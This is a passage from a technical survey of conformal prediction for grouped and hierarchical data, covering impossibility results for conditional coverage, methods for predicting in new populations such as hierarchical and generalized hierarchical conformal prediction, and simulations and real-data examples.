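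However, the gap is a poor measure of how uneven true coverage is. The smallest groups have only 30 to 45 people in each test sample, so their measured coverage varies by about five points by chance. With twelve groups of these sizes, a method with exactly 90% coverage in every group would still show a gap of more than ten points. Each group's average coverage over the 100 splits is less noisy, and with a single threshold these averages ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. The worst-covered group, black respondents with a college degree, had about 45 calibration cases per split. Separate calibration raised its coverage from 86.7% to 92.5% and added 0.44 answers to the average set. Part of the excess over 90% is due to rounding, since 45 cases give an exact coverage of 42/46, or 91.3%. So the survey is good evidence that separate calibration produces larger sets in small groups, but weak evidence that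 it makes true coverage more uneven.

Rafe and Das also tried a weighted average of each group's own threshold and the common one, with a weight of n_k/(n_k + 50) on the group's own. The gap was 13.3 points, and the average set contained 3.25 answers. This variant has no coverage guarantee.

### What no method can guarantee

No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible test population. One such population consists entirely of cases with features x and answer y, and coverage there requires the prediction set C(x) to contain y with probability at least 90%. Because this holds for every x and y, each possible answer, however implausible, must be in the set at least 90% of the time. A user could do as well without any data by reporting every possible answer with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise.

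A more modest goal is 90% coverage at each feature value within a single population. Average coverage can hide large differences here too. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider a feature and an answer that are independent standard normal variables, so the feature does not help predict the answer. The smallest region that contains 90% of the cases is a disc of radius 2.15. Its coverage is 97% when the feature is 0, 56% when it is 2, and zero beyond 2.15. The sensible band, ±1.645 everywhere, covers 90% at every feature value.

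When features are continuous, so that no exact value has positive probability, Vovk and Lei and Wasserman both prove that coverage at each feature value is out of reach. If a method has this coverage for every distribution, its intervals have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every feature value. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Take any distribution P, any feature value x and any answer y. Make a second distribution P′ that yields the case (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P.
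2. Under P′, a case with features exactly x has the answer y for certain, because P itself almost never produces x. Coverage at x therefore requires that C(x) contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
3. A sample of n cases from P′ contains no planted case with probability at least 1 − nε. With 1,000 cases and ε of one in a million, that is at least 99.9%. The method can hardly ever tell P′ from P, so under P, too, C(x) contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
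4. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the probability is at least 1 − α. This holds for every y, so the interval is usually infinite.

The result applies to every P with continuous features, including smooth and well-behaved ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) states that a method that has to be safe against the planted case everywhere gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point.

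Rounding the features to whole years and kilograms does not help much. Separate calibration works at common feature values, but Duchi and colleagues extend the theorem to values that have positive probability but are rare compared with 1/n. Suppose there are 100 calibration cases and 10,000 equally common combinations of features. By their bound, a method with 90% coverage at every combination gives an infinite interval with probability at least 70% at each of them.

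The user might settle for 90% coverage in every group of patients that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction run at 99% achieves this, because if the intervals miss only 1% of all patients, they miss at most 10% of any such group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with continuous features, no method can produce much shorter intervals. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, their theorem implies an average length of at least 5.15, against 3.29 for an ordinary 90% interval.

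Duchi and colleagues prove a similar result for whole populations, where the aim is (α, δ)-coverage for each individual hospital and not just on average over the draw of a hospital. They assume that all sets within a population have the same width and that no single population has a positive probability of being drawn. Any method that achieves the aim for every distribution then gives infinite sets with probability at least 1 − δ, for almost every population. This is again because the data almost certainly contain nothing from the population in question. The theorem does not apply to new-population coverage or ordinary (α, δ)-coverage because they average over the draw of the population.

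Something between the average and the individual population is still possible. Exact coverage at each feature value is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every weight function f, where 1{…} is 1 if the set contains the answer and 0 if not. A method can achieve this for a limited class of functions chosen in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among the ways to bypass the impossibility result in part. If f is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for others, the equation gives exact coverage for patients over 65, so coverage in groups is a special case.

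Duchi and colleagues extend the idea to populations, using weights that depend on known facts about each one, such as a hospital's size or whether it is rural. For each population in the data, they find the smallest threshold that covers more than a share 1 − α of its cases, then fit a quantile regression of these thresholds on the known facts. If "rural" is one of the facts, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a randomly drawn rural hospital has more than a share 1 − α of its cases covered, and the same holds for urban hospitals. This does not guarantee coverage for any particular hospital. When there are many facts, the regression needs a penalty to keep it stable, and the guarantee loosens by an amount that depends on the penalty.

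## Predicting for a population not seen before

Several methods achieve new-population coverage, the guarantee needed for, say, a patient at a hospital not in the data. They all treat the populations in the data and the new one as random draws from a wider collection.

### Two stages of chance

Suppose a researcher chooses K classrooms at random in a city and tests several children in each. She fits a model that predicts a child's test score from facts such as age and parents' income, and she wants a prediction interval for a child in a classroom she did not choose. Each chosen classroom k = 1, …, K has its own distribution P_k, drawn from a wider distribution Π, and its children are independent draws from P_k. The new classroom's distribution is one more draw from Π, and the new child is one draw from that distribution.

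Lee and colleagues extract from this model the symmetry that a rank argument needs. Write G_k for the list of all cases from population k, and G_{K+1} for the list from the new population, whose first entry is the case of interest. The data are hierarchically exchangeable if two conditions hold:

1. For every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to K + 1, (G_σ(1), …, G_σ(K+1)) has the same distribution as (G₁, …, G_{K+1}).
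2. Given the length of any one list, reordering the cases in it leaves the joint distribution of all the lists unchanged.

Only the proof uses the other entries of the new list, so nobody has to collect them. Hierarchical exchangeability allows any degree of similarity among children in the same classroom. Ordinary exchangeability is a stronger condition, because it also requires the joint distribution to stay the same when children from different classrooms trade places. The two conditions are the same when every population supplies exactly one case.

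Statisticians usually handle such data with a random-effects model, which describes both stages with formulas. A typical model gives the answer of case i in population j as β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼXᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ, where each population's intercept β₀ⱼ and slope β₁ⱼ are drawn from a normal distribution and εᵢⱼ is normal noise. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the Bayesian version, in which the populations' parameters share a prior distribution, so data from each population also inform the estimates for the others.

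The formulas give more precise intervals because they assume more about the data. In the earlier example, five patients each show the same error at every reading. If the five errors come from a normal distribution, the textbook formula gives a valid 90% interval for the sixth patient's error, which is the mean of the five plus or minus 2.3 times their standard deviation. Without the assumption of normality, no finite interval from five patients can guarantee 90% coverage. A user can also combine the two approaches by using the random-effects model to compute the scores for a conformal method, whose guarantee does not depend on the model.

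### Four methods

Dunn and colleagues (online 2018, journal 2023) proposed four distribution-free methods for predicting in a new population. The simplest versions predict a number without features and allow an error of α/2 at each end of the interval.

Double conformal prediction applies the ordinary method twice. For each of the K populations, it finds an interval that would miss a further case from that population with probability at most α/2. It then ranks the K lower ends and the K upper ends, and picks a final interval that would fail to contain a new population's own interval with probability at most α/2. A case from a new population can fall outside the final interval only if it falls outside its own population's interval or the final interval fails to contain that interval, so the probability of a miss is at most α. The method needs the same number of cases from each population,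 so if the numbers differ, it discards cases at random until they are equal.

For each population, pooling calculates the share of cases whose answer is at or below each value t. It then averages these shares, with equal weight for each population. The interval runs from the point where the averaged curve reaches α/2 to the point where it reaches 1 − α/2. If the answers are continuous, coverage approaches 1 − α as the number of populations grows, but Dunn and colleagues do not prove a coverage guarantee for a fixed number of populations. The method gives a finite interval even from one population, although one population provides no information about how populations differ.

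Single subsampling picks one case at random from each population and discards the rest. The K chosen cases and the new case are independent draws from the same mixture, so ordinary conformal prediction keeps its guarantee. The drawback is that the interval depends on which cases are picked.

Repeated subsampling makes this draw many times, computes a p-value for each candidate answer each time, and keeps the answers whose average p-value is at least α. The average of several valid p-values may not itself be valid, but twice the average is. The method therefore guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α in general, or 80% when the target is 90%.

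| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Populations needed for a finite 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Double conformal | 1 − α | 39, with 39 cases in each |
| Pooling | 1 − α in the limit of many populations | 1 |
| Single subsampling | 1 − α | 19 |
| Repeated subsampling | 1 − 2α | 20 |

When the data include features and the score is the absolute error, only large scores count against an answer, and ten populations are enough for the two subsampling methods.

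### Simulated populations and tired drivers

In their main simulation, Dunn and colleagues drew each population's mean from N(0,1) and then drew 100 cases from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. They varied the number of populations from 5 to 1,000 and ran every setting 1,000 times with a 90% target. A case from a new population has variance 2, so the shortest possible 90% interval is 4.65 long.

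Double conformal prediction covered nearly every new case, and with 200 or more populations its intervals had average lengths between 7.8 and 8.6. The intervals are too long because the method adds the two error rates. With very many populations, their ends approach ±(1.96 + 1.96), which gives a length of 7.84 and a coverage of 99.4%. Pooling gave the shortest intervals but covered less than 90% with up to about 35 populations. The subsampling methods tended to cover more than 90% with few populations and close to 90% with many. Changing the number of cases per population from 100 to 40 or 1,000 had little effect on these results.

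The two subsampling methods differ mainly in how reproducible they are. In a version with one feature, Dunn and colleagues kept one data set of 100 populations fixed and repeated only the random choice of cases, 1,000 times. The lower end of the single-subsampling interval varied between −3.7 and −1.2. The upper end of the repeated-subsampling interval stayed between 2.4 and 2.7.

Dunn and colleagues also used data from a study of 18 commercial drivers who slept three hours a night for nine nights. They wanted to predict a driver's average reaction time from the number of short nights and the driver's reaction time before the study. They held out one driver at a time and predicted each of that driver's nine readings from the other 17 drivers. They repeated this 1,000 times because all three methods involve random choices.

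| Method | Coverage, 90% target | 85% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87% | 83% | 78% |
| Single subsampling | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| Repeated subsampling | 95% | 91% | 84% |

Single subsampling covers more than its target because of rounding. The 17 drivers and the held-out one make 18 ranks. For a 90% target, the rule excludes only the highest rank, so the coverage is 17/18, or 94.4%. For the two lower targets, it excludes the highest two and the highest three ranks, which gives 88.9% and 83.3%.

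Pooling gave the shortest intervals for most combinations of nights and starting time. Repeated subsampling gave shorter intervals than single subsampling in about half of the combinations, and its lengths varied least. Dunn and colleagues suspected that pooling was undermined by several drivers who had unusually high or low errors on all their readings. Hierarchical exchangeability allows for such drivers, so the more likely cause of the low coverage is that pooling used about half the drivers to fit the model and only nine to set the threshold.

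The study is a better test of condition 1 than of condition 2. A driver's nine readings come in order of increasing sleep loss, so they are exchangeable only if somebody picks the night at random. The 95% coverage is an average over all nine nights, and it could be lower after the ninth night alone.

### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Lee and colleagues combine a guarantee of 1 − α with the use of every case. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, works as follows:

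1. Set aside K whole populations for calibration, and fit the model on the others.
2. Give each calibration population a weight of 1/(K + 1), and split it equally among the population's cases.
3. Give the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) to a score of infinity.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest value with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it.

Suppose a clinic has blood-pressure readings from five patients and wants an 80% interval for a reading from a sixth. The errors, in mmHg, are:

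| Patient | Readings | Errors | Weight of each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | all between 1 and 6 | 1/120 |
| 2 | 4 | 7, 9, 12, 14 | 1/24 |
| 3 | 2 | 8, 11 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1 | 13 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10, 15, 16, 17, 20 | 1/30 |
| Placeholder | – | infinity | 1/6 |

The five patients together have a weight of 5/6. The error of 20 has a weight of 1/30, and removing it leaves exactly 0.8, so the threshold is 17. If the clinic treated the 32 readings as exchangeable, the threshold would be the 27th smallest error, which is 13, because patient 1's many small errors would lower it. Pooling gives patient 1 no more weight than the others but has no placeholder, and its threshold is 14. With single subsampling, the threshold is the largest of five randomly chosen errors, which can range from 13 to 20.

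Pooling and hierarchical conformal prediction differ only in the placeholder. Lee and colleagues use this to show that, under hierarchical exchangeability, pooling covers a new case with probability at least (1 − α)K/(K + 1). For a 90% target, this lower bound is 81% with nine calibration populations and 89.1% with 99. They also show that the split version of repeated subsampling is hierarchical conformal prediction applied to a resampled data set. This raises the guarantee for that version from 1 − 2α to 1 − α, provided that the population sizes are also exchangeable.

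### The rank argument with whole populations

The proof replaces the rank of a case by the share of a population's scores that lie below a threshold. Once the model is fixed, it goes like this:

1. Imagine that all the scores in the new population were known. Give each of the K + 1 populations a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its cases, and let q be the 1 − α quantile of all these scores. For each population, take the share of its scores at or below q. By the definition of q, the average of the K + 1 shares is at least 1 − α.
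2. Reordering the populations, or the cases inside one, does not change q.
3. The cases in the new population are exchangeable, so the new case is as likely as any other case there to have a score at or below q. That probability equals the expected share for the new population.
4. The populations are exchangeable, so the expected share is the same for all K + 1. It therefore equals the expected average of the shares, which is at least 1 − α by step 1.
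5. The real threshold puts the new population's whole weight at infinity. This can only raise the quantile, so the threshold is at least q, and the coverage is at least 1 − α.

If scores from different populations never tie, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). With 99 calibration populations and a 90% target, the coverage lies between 90% and 92%. For a single population, the numerator was 1 because the placeholder stood for one score and did not change whether the new case was covered. Here the placeholder stands for a whole population, including imaginary cases whose scores would have been low, and replacing those scores with infinity can raise the threshold.

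Lee and colleagues compared their method with three of the earlier methods in simulations with an 80% target. They used half of the populations to fit a linear regression and the other half for calibration, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Method | 10 calibration populations, 2 cases each: coverage, length | 50 calibration populations, 5 cases each: coverage, length |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
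| Pooling | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 89.4%, 5.75 | 96.3%, 6.34 |
| Single subsampling | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |

The figures for double conformal prediction cannot come from the rule that Lee and colleagues state. With an error rate of 10% inside each population, that rule would give infinite intervals for two or five cases, so the program presumably used a slightly different one.

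With ten calibration populations, hierarchical conformal prediction gave intervals 12% longer than single subsampling, which also has the coverage guarantee. With 50, the intervals were equally long, but coverage varied less from run to run under hierarchical conformal prediction. The standard errors that Lee and colleagues report imply a standard deviation in coverage of about 3 percentage points for this method and between 5 and 6 for single subsampling. The case for using all the data, as hierarchical conformal prediction does, is therefore strong with 50 populations but mixed with ten.

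Splitting the populations between fitting and calibration works less well when there are few of them. Lee and colleagues give a hierarchical jackknife+, which leaves out one population at a time and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α. Their hierarchical version of full conformal prediction guarantees at least 1 − α, but it requires trying every possible list of cases for the new population, and they consider it only of theoretical interest.

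### Repeated measurements and the price of second-moment coverage

The method for second-moment coverage, described earlier, uses the smaller score from each pair of measurements of one person. A person with more than two measurements contributes all possible pairs, which share that person's weight equally. For example, errors of 7, 9, 12 and 14 form six pairs. The smaller error is 7 in three of them, 9 in two and 12 in one, so 14 is never used.

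People with a single measurement supply no pairs, so the guarantee applies only to the kind of person who has at least two. If a clinic measures sicker patients more often, those with at least two measurements will be sicker than its patients in general. Triples of measurements would control the third moment in the same way, but a finite threshold for a 90% target would then require at least 999 people with three measurements each.

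Lee and colleagues also measured how much wider the prediction intervals become on the Lorenz 96 model, a set of equations that climate scientists use as a simplified model of the atmosphere. They predicted the state at one location. For calibration, they ran the model from 800 starting states, 50 times each with slightly perturbed starting values. The target coverage was 80%, so the limit on the second moment was 0.04.

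| Forecast | Method | Average miss rate | Second moment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near future | average coverage | 20.1% | 0.055 | 1.49 |
| Near future | second-moment coverage | 17.5% | 0.044 | 1.58 |
| Far future | average coverage | 23.1% | 0.170 | 10.4 |
| Far future | second-moment coverage | 6.3% | 0.048 | 22.0 |

The stronger guarantee made the near-future intervals 6% longer and more than doubled the length of the far-future ones. In the far future, the method for average coverage had a second moment of its miss rate of 0.170. Missing every run from one starting state in five and none from the others would have given 0.2. So the misses were concentrated on a minority of starting states, and changing the threshold can reduce them only by widening every interval. All these figures come from a single calibration sample, which may be why the second moments are slightly above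 the limit even for the method designed to meet it.

### Few populations, wide intervals

The most serious objection to this approach is that many users have only a few populations. To get a finite threshold, hierarchical conformal prediction needs as many calibration populations as the ordinary method needs cases. For a 90% interval that is nine populations, however many cases each one has.

If A and B from the earlier example are the only two calibration populations, each has a weight of one third and so does the placeholder. The 90% interval is then infinite, even with a million cases from each population. The highest target with a finite interval is two thirds, where the threshold is the largest error in the data. With 1,000 cases from each population, that threshold would typically be around 10, about twice the 4.93 that covers 90% of B. The guarantee is for a third population, and two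 populations give very little information about how large its errors might be. Intervals this wide would be unnecessary if the next case were sure to come from A or B. A better distribution-free method would not help much, because in the worst case each population supplies only one distinct score, as with the five patients.

Having just enough populations also causes a problem. The scores above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most α(K + 1) − 1 populations, which for a 90% target is zero with nine populations and one with 19. With nine, the threshold is therefore the largest score in the data set, and collecting more cases from the same populations tends to make the interval longer, because the maximum is taken over more scores. Single subsampling avoids this because it takes the largest of only nine scores, one from each population.

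Lee and colleagues leave open whether a study should have many small populations or a few large ones. A rough calculation favours many small ones. Suppose that half of the populations in the wider collection are like A and half are like B, so that the right threshold is 3.85. With K populations of N cases each, the weighted share of calibration scores below 3.85 has variance

(b + w/N)/K,

where b is the variance of coverage between populations, here 0.01, and w is the average variance within them, here 0.08. An error in this share passes almost directly into the coverage. For 1,000 cases in all, the standard deviation is 3.3 percentage points with ten populations of 100, 1.3 points with 100 populations of ten, and 0.9 points with 1,000 populations of one. The comparison changes if recruiting a new population costs much more than collecting another case, as it usually does with hospitals.

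A cluster randomised trial assigns a treatment to whole groups, such as all the patients of one doctor, and may have too few groups for useful conformal prediction. Wang, Li and Yu, in *Conformal causal inference for cluster randomized trials*, use hierarchical conformal prediction to predict how much a treatment would change an individual patient's outcome. The groups must be split between the two arms, and within each arm between fitting and calibration. With 20 groups, their intervals for a group's average outcome at a 90% target cover the whole number line. They recommend a 95% target only with 80 groups or more, 90% with 40 to 79, and 80% with 20 to 39.

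Their example is a trial of a pain-management programme with 106 primary care providers and up to ten patients for each. The outcome is a pain score from 1 to 10, so effects can range from −9 to 9. The 90% intervals for an individual patient's effect had an average length of 6.9, and only 5.5% of them contained only beneficial effects. At a 60% target, the average length was 3.1 and the share was 26%. So even a trial with more than a hundred populations gives little information about an individual patient in a new population, although part of the width is due to variation between patients of the same provider. The problem is easier when some cases from the population of interest are already available, and Dunn and colleagues treat that problem separately.

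### When populations are random draws

The assumption holds in the classroom study because the researcher drew the classrooms at random from a list. The guarantee applies to another classroom drawn at random from that list, but not to a classroom in another city or to one that a head teacher picks because its pupils are struggling.

Most collections of populations are not independent draws from a common distribution. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups in a trial are, and they note that this assumption is standard in the analysis of such trials. But randomisation decides which groups get the treatment, and the groups in the trial are often those that agreed to take part. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their intervals as informative for new patients and groups from the same source population as the trial's. Similarly, hospitals that share their records with researchers may well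 be larger and better equipped than the next hospital to install the model.

The swap test from ordinary exchangeability works here with whole populations. The user asks whether exchanging the new hospital with one of the old ones would change the joint distribution. Three things commonly make the answer yes:

- Somebody chose the new hospital for a reason connected with its patients or its data.
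- The user knows something relevant that sets it apart, for instance that it is rural when nearly all the others are urban. Calibrating on the rural hospitals alone restores the symmetry, but it may leave too few of them for a finite interval.
- It has closer ties to some of the old hospitals than to others, for instance because three of them belong to the same chain. Hierarchical exchangeability allows populations to be dependent, but every pair has to be dependent in the same way.

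If none of these applies, it is reasonable to treat the hospitals as exchangeable, but without a sampling design this remains a judgement. The 90% figure is then only as reliable as the user's belief that nothing sets the new hospital apart.

### When the size of a population carries information

Lee and colleagues treat the number of cases in a population as part of the random draw, so the theorem still holds for one case from a randomly drawn population when size is related to how hard the population is to predict. Users often want coverage over all cases instead, which can be lower. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients are stable, with errors like those in A and two readings each, and half are unstable, with errors like those in B and 20 readings each. With many patients, the 90% threshold is again 3.85, which covers only 80% of the readings from unstable patients. If the clinic uses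 the interval at every reading, ten out of eleven readings come from unstable patients, and coverage over all readings is about 82%.

The coverage guarantee can also fail if the new population's size does not come from the same process as the other populations' sizes. For example, a clinic may calibrate on patients with long histories and then use the interval for patients at their first visit. If patients with long histories are sicker, the two groups are not exchangeable. Wang and colleagues point out that a user who knows the new population's size can calibrate only on populations of that size, though this again reduces the number of populations.

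Sometimes the investigator fixes the sizes in advance, say 1,000 cases from one hospital and five from each of the others, so the sizes carry no information about the patients. Condition 1 then fails, but only because the fixed sizes make the hospitals non-exchangeable. Single subsampling is unaffected, since it takes one case from each population regardless of size, and pooling keeps its guarantee in the limit of many populations. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) restores the condition by assigning the new population a size taken from one of the observed ones. Without such a step, the exact guarantee of hierarchical conformal prediction does not cover these designs. In simulations by Dunn and colleagues with 1,000 cases in one population and five in each of the others, the subsampling methods typically reached the 90% target, while pooling fell about five percentage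 points short even with 20 or more populations.

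## Using a few cases from the new population, or covering all of it

When someone wants a prediction interval at a new hospital, the hospital often already has labels for a few of its own patients. Five or ten such cases show whether the model tends to predict too high or too low there, and roughly how large its errors are. But ordinary conformal prediction needs at least nine calibration cases to give a finite 90% interval, and hierarchical conformal prediction, which calibrates on other populations, doesn't use the new hospital's cases.

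The early cases can shorten the intervals by moving the model's predictions towards the hospital's own level and by replacing part of the infinite placeholder that stands for the hospital in the calibration.

### Why the new cases cannot simply join the calibration data

Hierarchical exchangeability treats each population's list of cases, including its length, as one object. Suppose a survey office has interviewed between 21 and 250 people in each of 20 areas, and has five interviews so far in a new area. The new area's list is always the shortest, so swapping it with another area's list changes the joint distribution, even if people in all the areas are alike.

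This mismatch can reduce coverage. Suppose nine patients have one reading each and a tenth has hundreds, and the clinic wants an 85% interval for the tenth patient's next reading. All the errors are independent draws from one distribution. If the clinic gives each patient a tenth of the weight, the eight smallest of the nine single errors contribute 0.8, and the tenth patient's own readings nearly always add the remaining 0.05. The threshold is therefore almost always the eighth smallest of the nine errors, which gives about 80% coverage instead of 85%.

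The problem disappears if the analyst knows the new population's final size, and if that size arose in the same way as the others. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* gives the rule for this situation. Suppose there are nine calibration classes and a new class of 25 pupils, ten of whom have taken a test. The new class has a weight of one tenth, so each of its ten known scores gets 1/250. The 15 missing scores leave 6% of the total weight at infinity, compared with 10% if nobody in the class had taken the test.

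Often there is no final size. A hospital keeps admitting patients, or an analyst decides in advance to start predicting after ten cases.

### Lending the new population a size

Generalized hierarchical conformal prediction deals with this by giving the test population the size of another population. With o labelled cases from the test population, it works as follows:

1. Keep the populations that have more than o cases. Fit a global model on the others.
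2. Pick one of the kept populations at random as a donor. Treat its size N as the size of the test population, and drop the donor from the calibration data.
3. In the test population and in each remaining calibration population, set aside the first o/2 cases, rounded down. Use them to adjust the global model to that population, by the same rule everywhere.
4. Compute scores for the cases not set aside. Give every population the same total weight, and split it equally among these cases. In the test population, the N − o cases that nobody has seen leave their share of the weight at infinity.
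5. Take the 1 − α quantile as the threshold.

The donation works because the method assumes that sizes carry no information about the populations. Shuffling sizes among the populations, as the donation does, therefore does not change their joint distribution. The donor must be removed from the calibration data because its size would otherwise appear twice, which would again distinguish the test population from the others. After the donation the populations are hierarchically exchangeable, and the proof continues as for the ordinary hierarchical method, except with less weight at infinity.

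If o is small, step 1 may keep nearly every population and leave few for fitting the global model. A large donated size also wastes the early cases. With o = 10, a donated size of 21 leaves 69% of the test population's weight at infinity, and a donated size of 100 leaves 95%. A variant therefore keeps only the smallest eligible populations, and at most half of the total. Any selection rule that depends only on the population sizes and o preserves the guarantee. If no population has more than o cases, the method reduces to split conformal prediction within the test population.

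The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α under three assumptions:

- The distributions of the populations, including the test population, are exchangeable.
- The sizes are exchangeable and independent of those distributions.
- The cases in each population are independent draws from its distribution.

Using the early cases requires a stronger assumption about population sizes than ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction, which allows a population's size to be related to how hard it is to predict. Without ties, coverage also has an upper limit, which is 91.1% with 100 eligible populations of 21 cases each, o = 20 and a 90% target.

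Even with the early cases, the guarantee is an average over the draw of the test population and need not hold for each particular hospital. Suppose many populations are available, half like A and half like B in the earlier example. Both kinds have a mean error of zero, so shifting the predictions to the local mean changes almost nothing, and coverage in B stays near 80%. Estimating each population's spread from the cases set aside and dividing its errors by that estimate would help much more. The guarantee still holds if every population is treated the same way.

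### Simulated populations and Californian incomes

In the main simulation, each of 1,000 runs drew 20 populations of 21 cases and one test population. A hidden shift with a standard deviation of 5 moved all the answers in each population up or down together. The global model was a random forest, an average of many decision trees, fitted on ten populations. Of the other ten, one was the donor and nine were used for calibration. The local adjustment was a weighted average of the forest's prediction and the mean of the cases set aside. The target coverage was 90%.

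| Cases from the test population | Coverage | Average length | Average length without local adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 27.5 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 91.8% | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| 15 | 91.0% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 89.3% | 13.6 | 26.7 |

The standard error of the coverage figures is about one percentage point, so 89.3% is consistent with the guarantee. For comparison, the average length was 33.5 for ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction and 30.5 for single subsampling.

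Part of the gain comes from calibration. With no early cases, 10% of the weight is at infinity and the threshold is the largest of 189 scores. With 20 early cases, the threshold is the 99th smallest of 109. But better calibration alone would have reduced the length only to 26.7 (last column), so most of the gain comes from adjusting the predictions.

The adjustment could have been much better. Its weight on the local mean is t/(T + t), where t is the number of cases set aside and T is the number of populations used for fitting. This weight doesn't depend on how much the populations differ. In a version of the simulation with sizes of around 25, a fixed weight of 6/7 on the local mean cut the average length from 14.5 to 6.7 with 20 early cases, and from 27.2 to 9.0 with five. In another design, with no hidden shift, the best possible global model and five early cases, the length was 5.7 with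 a weight of 6/7 and 4.4 with a weight of 1/7. A user can choose the weight by testing different values on the populations reserved for fitting, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

In a further simulation, a population's size was correlated with its hidden shift, by up to 0.75 in either direction. Coverage never fell below 89.1%. However, this kind of violation is favourable because the method fitted its model on the larger populations and calibrated on the smaller ones. The correlation makes those two groups differ more than a test population would typically differ from the larger ones, so the errors in the calibration data were probably too large, which raises coverage. If small populations were easier to predict than large ones, coverage could fall.

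The method has also been applied to incomes in the American Community Survey, an ongoing survey by the US Census Bureau. The data covered foreign-born adults in California aged 25 to 54 who had entered the country in 2000 or later and usually worked at least 40 hours a week. The survey had 212 areas with at least 21 such people, and the median number in these areas was 46. In each of 1,000 trials, 20 areas and a test area were drawn at random, and the method predicted the income of the 21st person in the test area with a target coverage of 90%.

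| Method | Cases from the test area | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized hierarchical | 0 | 98.3% | $523,000 |
| Generalized hierarchical | 5 | 97.0% | $316,000 |
| Generalized hierarchical | 10 | 96.3% | $248,000 |
| Generalized hierarchical | 20 | 93.8% | $175,000 |
| Ordinary hierarchical | none | 98.3% | $531,000 |
| Single subsampling | none | 89.7% | $249,000 |
| Repeated subsampling | none | 95.8% | $248,000 |
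| Pooling | none | 88.2% | $153,000 |

Interval length fell by two thirds, from $531,000 to $175,000, but this overstates the benefit of 20 local cases. With ten calibration areas and a 90% target, the ordinary hierarchical threshold is the 99th percentile of the finite scores, which is high because incomes have a long upper tail. Single subsampling has the same 90% guarantee and needs no local cases. The generalized method needs about ten local cases to match single subsampling's interval length, and with 20 its intervals are 30% shorter. At an 80% target, where the tail matters less, 20 local cases reduced the ordinary hierarchical method's length by 26%, from $140,000 to $104,000.

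Calibrating on the test area alone, with half of its cases used for fitting, gave 90% intervals that were infinite with fewer than 20 cases and averaged $211,000 in length with 20. Using data from other areas was therefore still worthwhile at 20 cases. Even the best intervals with a guarantee extend almost $90,000 on either side of the prediction, which is too wide to be much use for predicting one person's income.

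The donor is chosen at random, so two analysts with the same data can report different intervals. A version that averages over all possible donors removes this variation, but its proof requires the 1 − α/2 quantile instead of the 1 − α quantile. It also excludes the local adjustment, which produced most of the gain in the simulations.

### A population that is already in the data

With ten or more cases from the population of interest, an analyst can calibrate on that population alone and use the other populations only to improve the score. Dunn and colleagues study this approach for predicting a number without features. Both of their methods apply full conformal prediction within the population of interest.

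Their simpler method scores a case by its distance from the population's mean. The alternative replaces this mean with a James–Stein estimate, which pulls it towards the average of all the populations' means. The pull, as a fraction of the distance between the two, is

(k − 2)(σ̂²/n) / Σ(Ȳ_j − ν)²,

with a maximum of 1. Here k is the number of populations, n and σ̂² are the number and variance of the population's own cases, Ȳ_j is the mean of population j, and ν is the average of these means. The pull is strong if the population's own mean is unreliable or the populations are similar. For 100 populations whose true means follow N(0,1), and 20 cases in the population of interest, it is about 5% if the cases have variance 1 and about 82% if they have variance 100.

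Dunn and colleagues simulated both variances, with 20 cases per population and between 5 and 1,000 populations. Coverage was typically about 90%, the target level, with no clear difference between the methods. With 20 cases, uncertainty about the mean adds only about 2.5% to the length of a normal prediction interval, so knowing the mean exactly would shorten the interval by no more than that.

The shrinkage score does not reduce the number of cases needed, because the other populations' scores are not used to set the threshold. Under the rule of Dunn and colleagues, which keeps an answer whose p-value equals α, a finite 90% interval requires ten cases from the new population. The guarantee then holds for that population, however unusual it is. The proof relies only on reordering that population's own cases, so the populations do not have to be randomly drawn.

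### Symmetries other than reordering

The proof of conformal prediction compares the data with their reorderings. *SymmPI* (Dobriban and Yu, 2024) generalises this to other transformations that leave the distribution of the data unchanged, such as rotations of a physical measurement that has no preferred direction, or relabellings of the points in a network that keep all its links in place. For data from several populations, the transformations reorder whole populations and the cases inside each one.

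The general method inserts a candidate for the missing value, processes the completed data, and computes a number such as the new case's score. It then applies random transformations to the processed data, recomputes the number after each one, and keeps the candidate if the original number is no larger than the 1 − α quantile of the recomputed numbers. The processing must fit the symmetry, meaning that transforming the data and then processing them gives the same distribution as processing first and then transforming. When the transformations only reorder the data, the method amounts to conformal prediction.

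Dobriban and Yu work out a version for K populations with M cases each, where one answer in the last population is missing:

1. Insert a candidate for the missing answer.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each population, and the average of the K means.
3. Choose a centre for each population. This is the overall average if the population's own mean lies within two standard errors of it, and the population's own mean otherwise.
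4. Score each case by its distance from the centre, divided by the population's standard deviation.
5. Keep the candidate if its score is no higher than the 1 − α quantile of all K × M scores.

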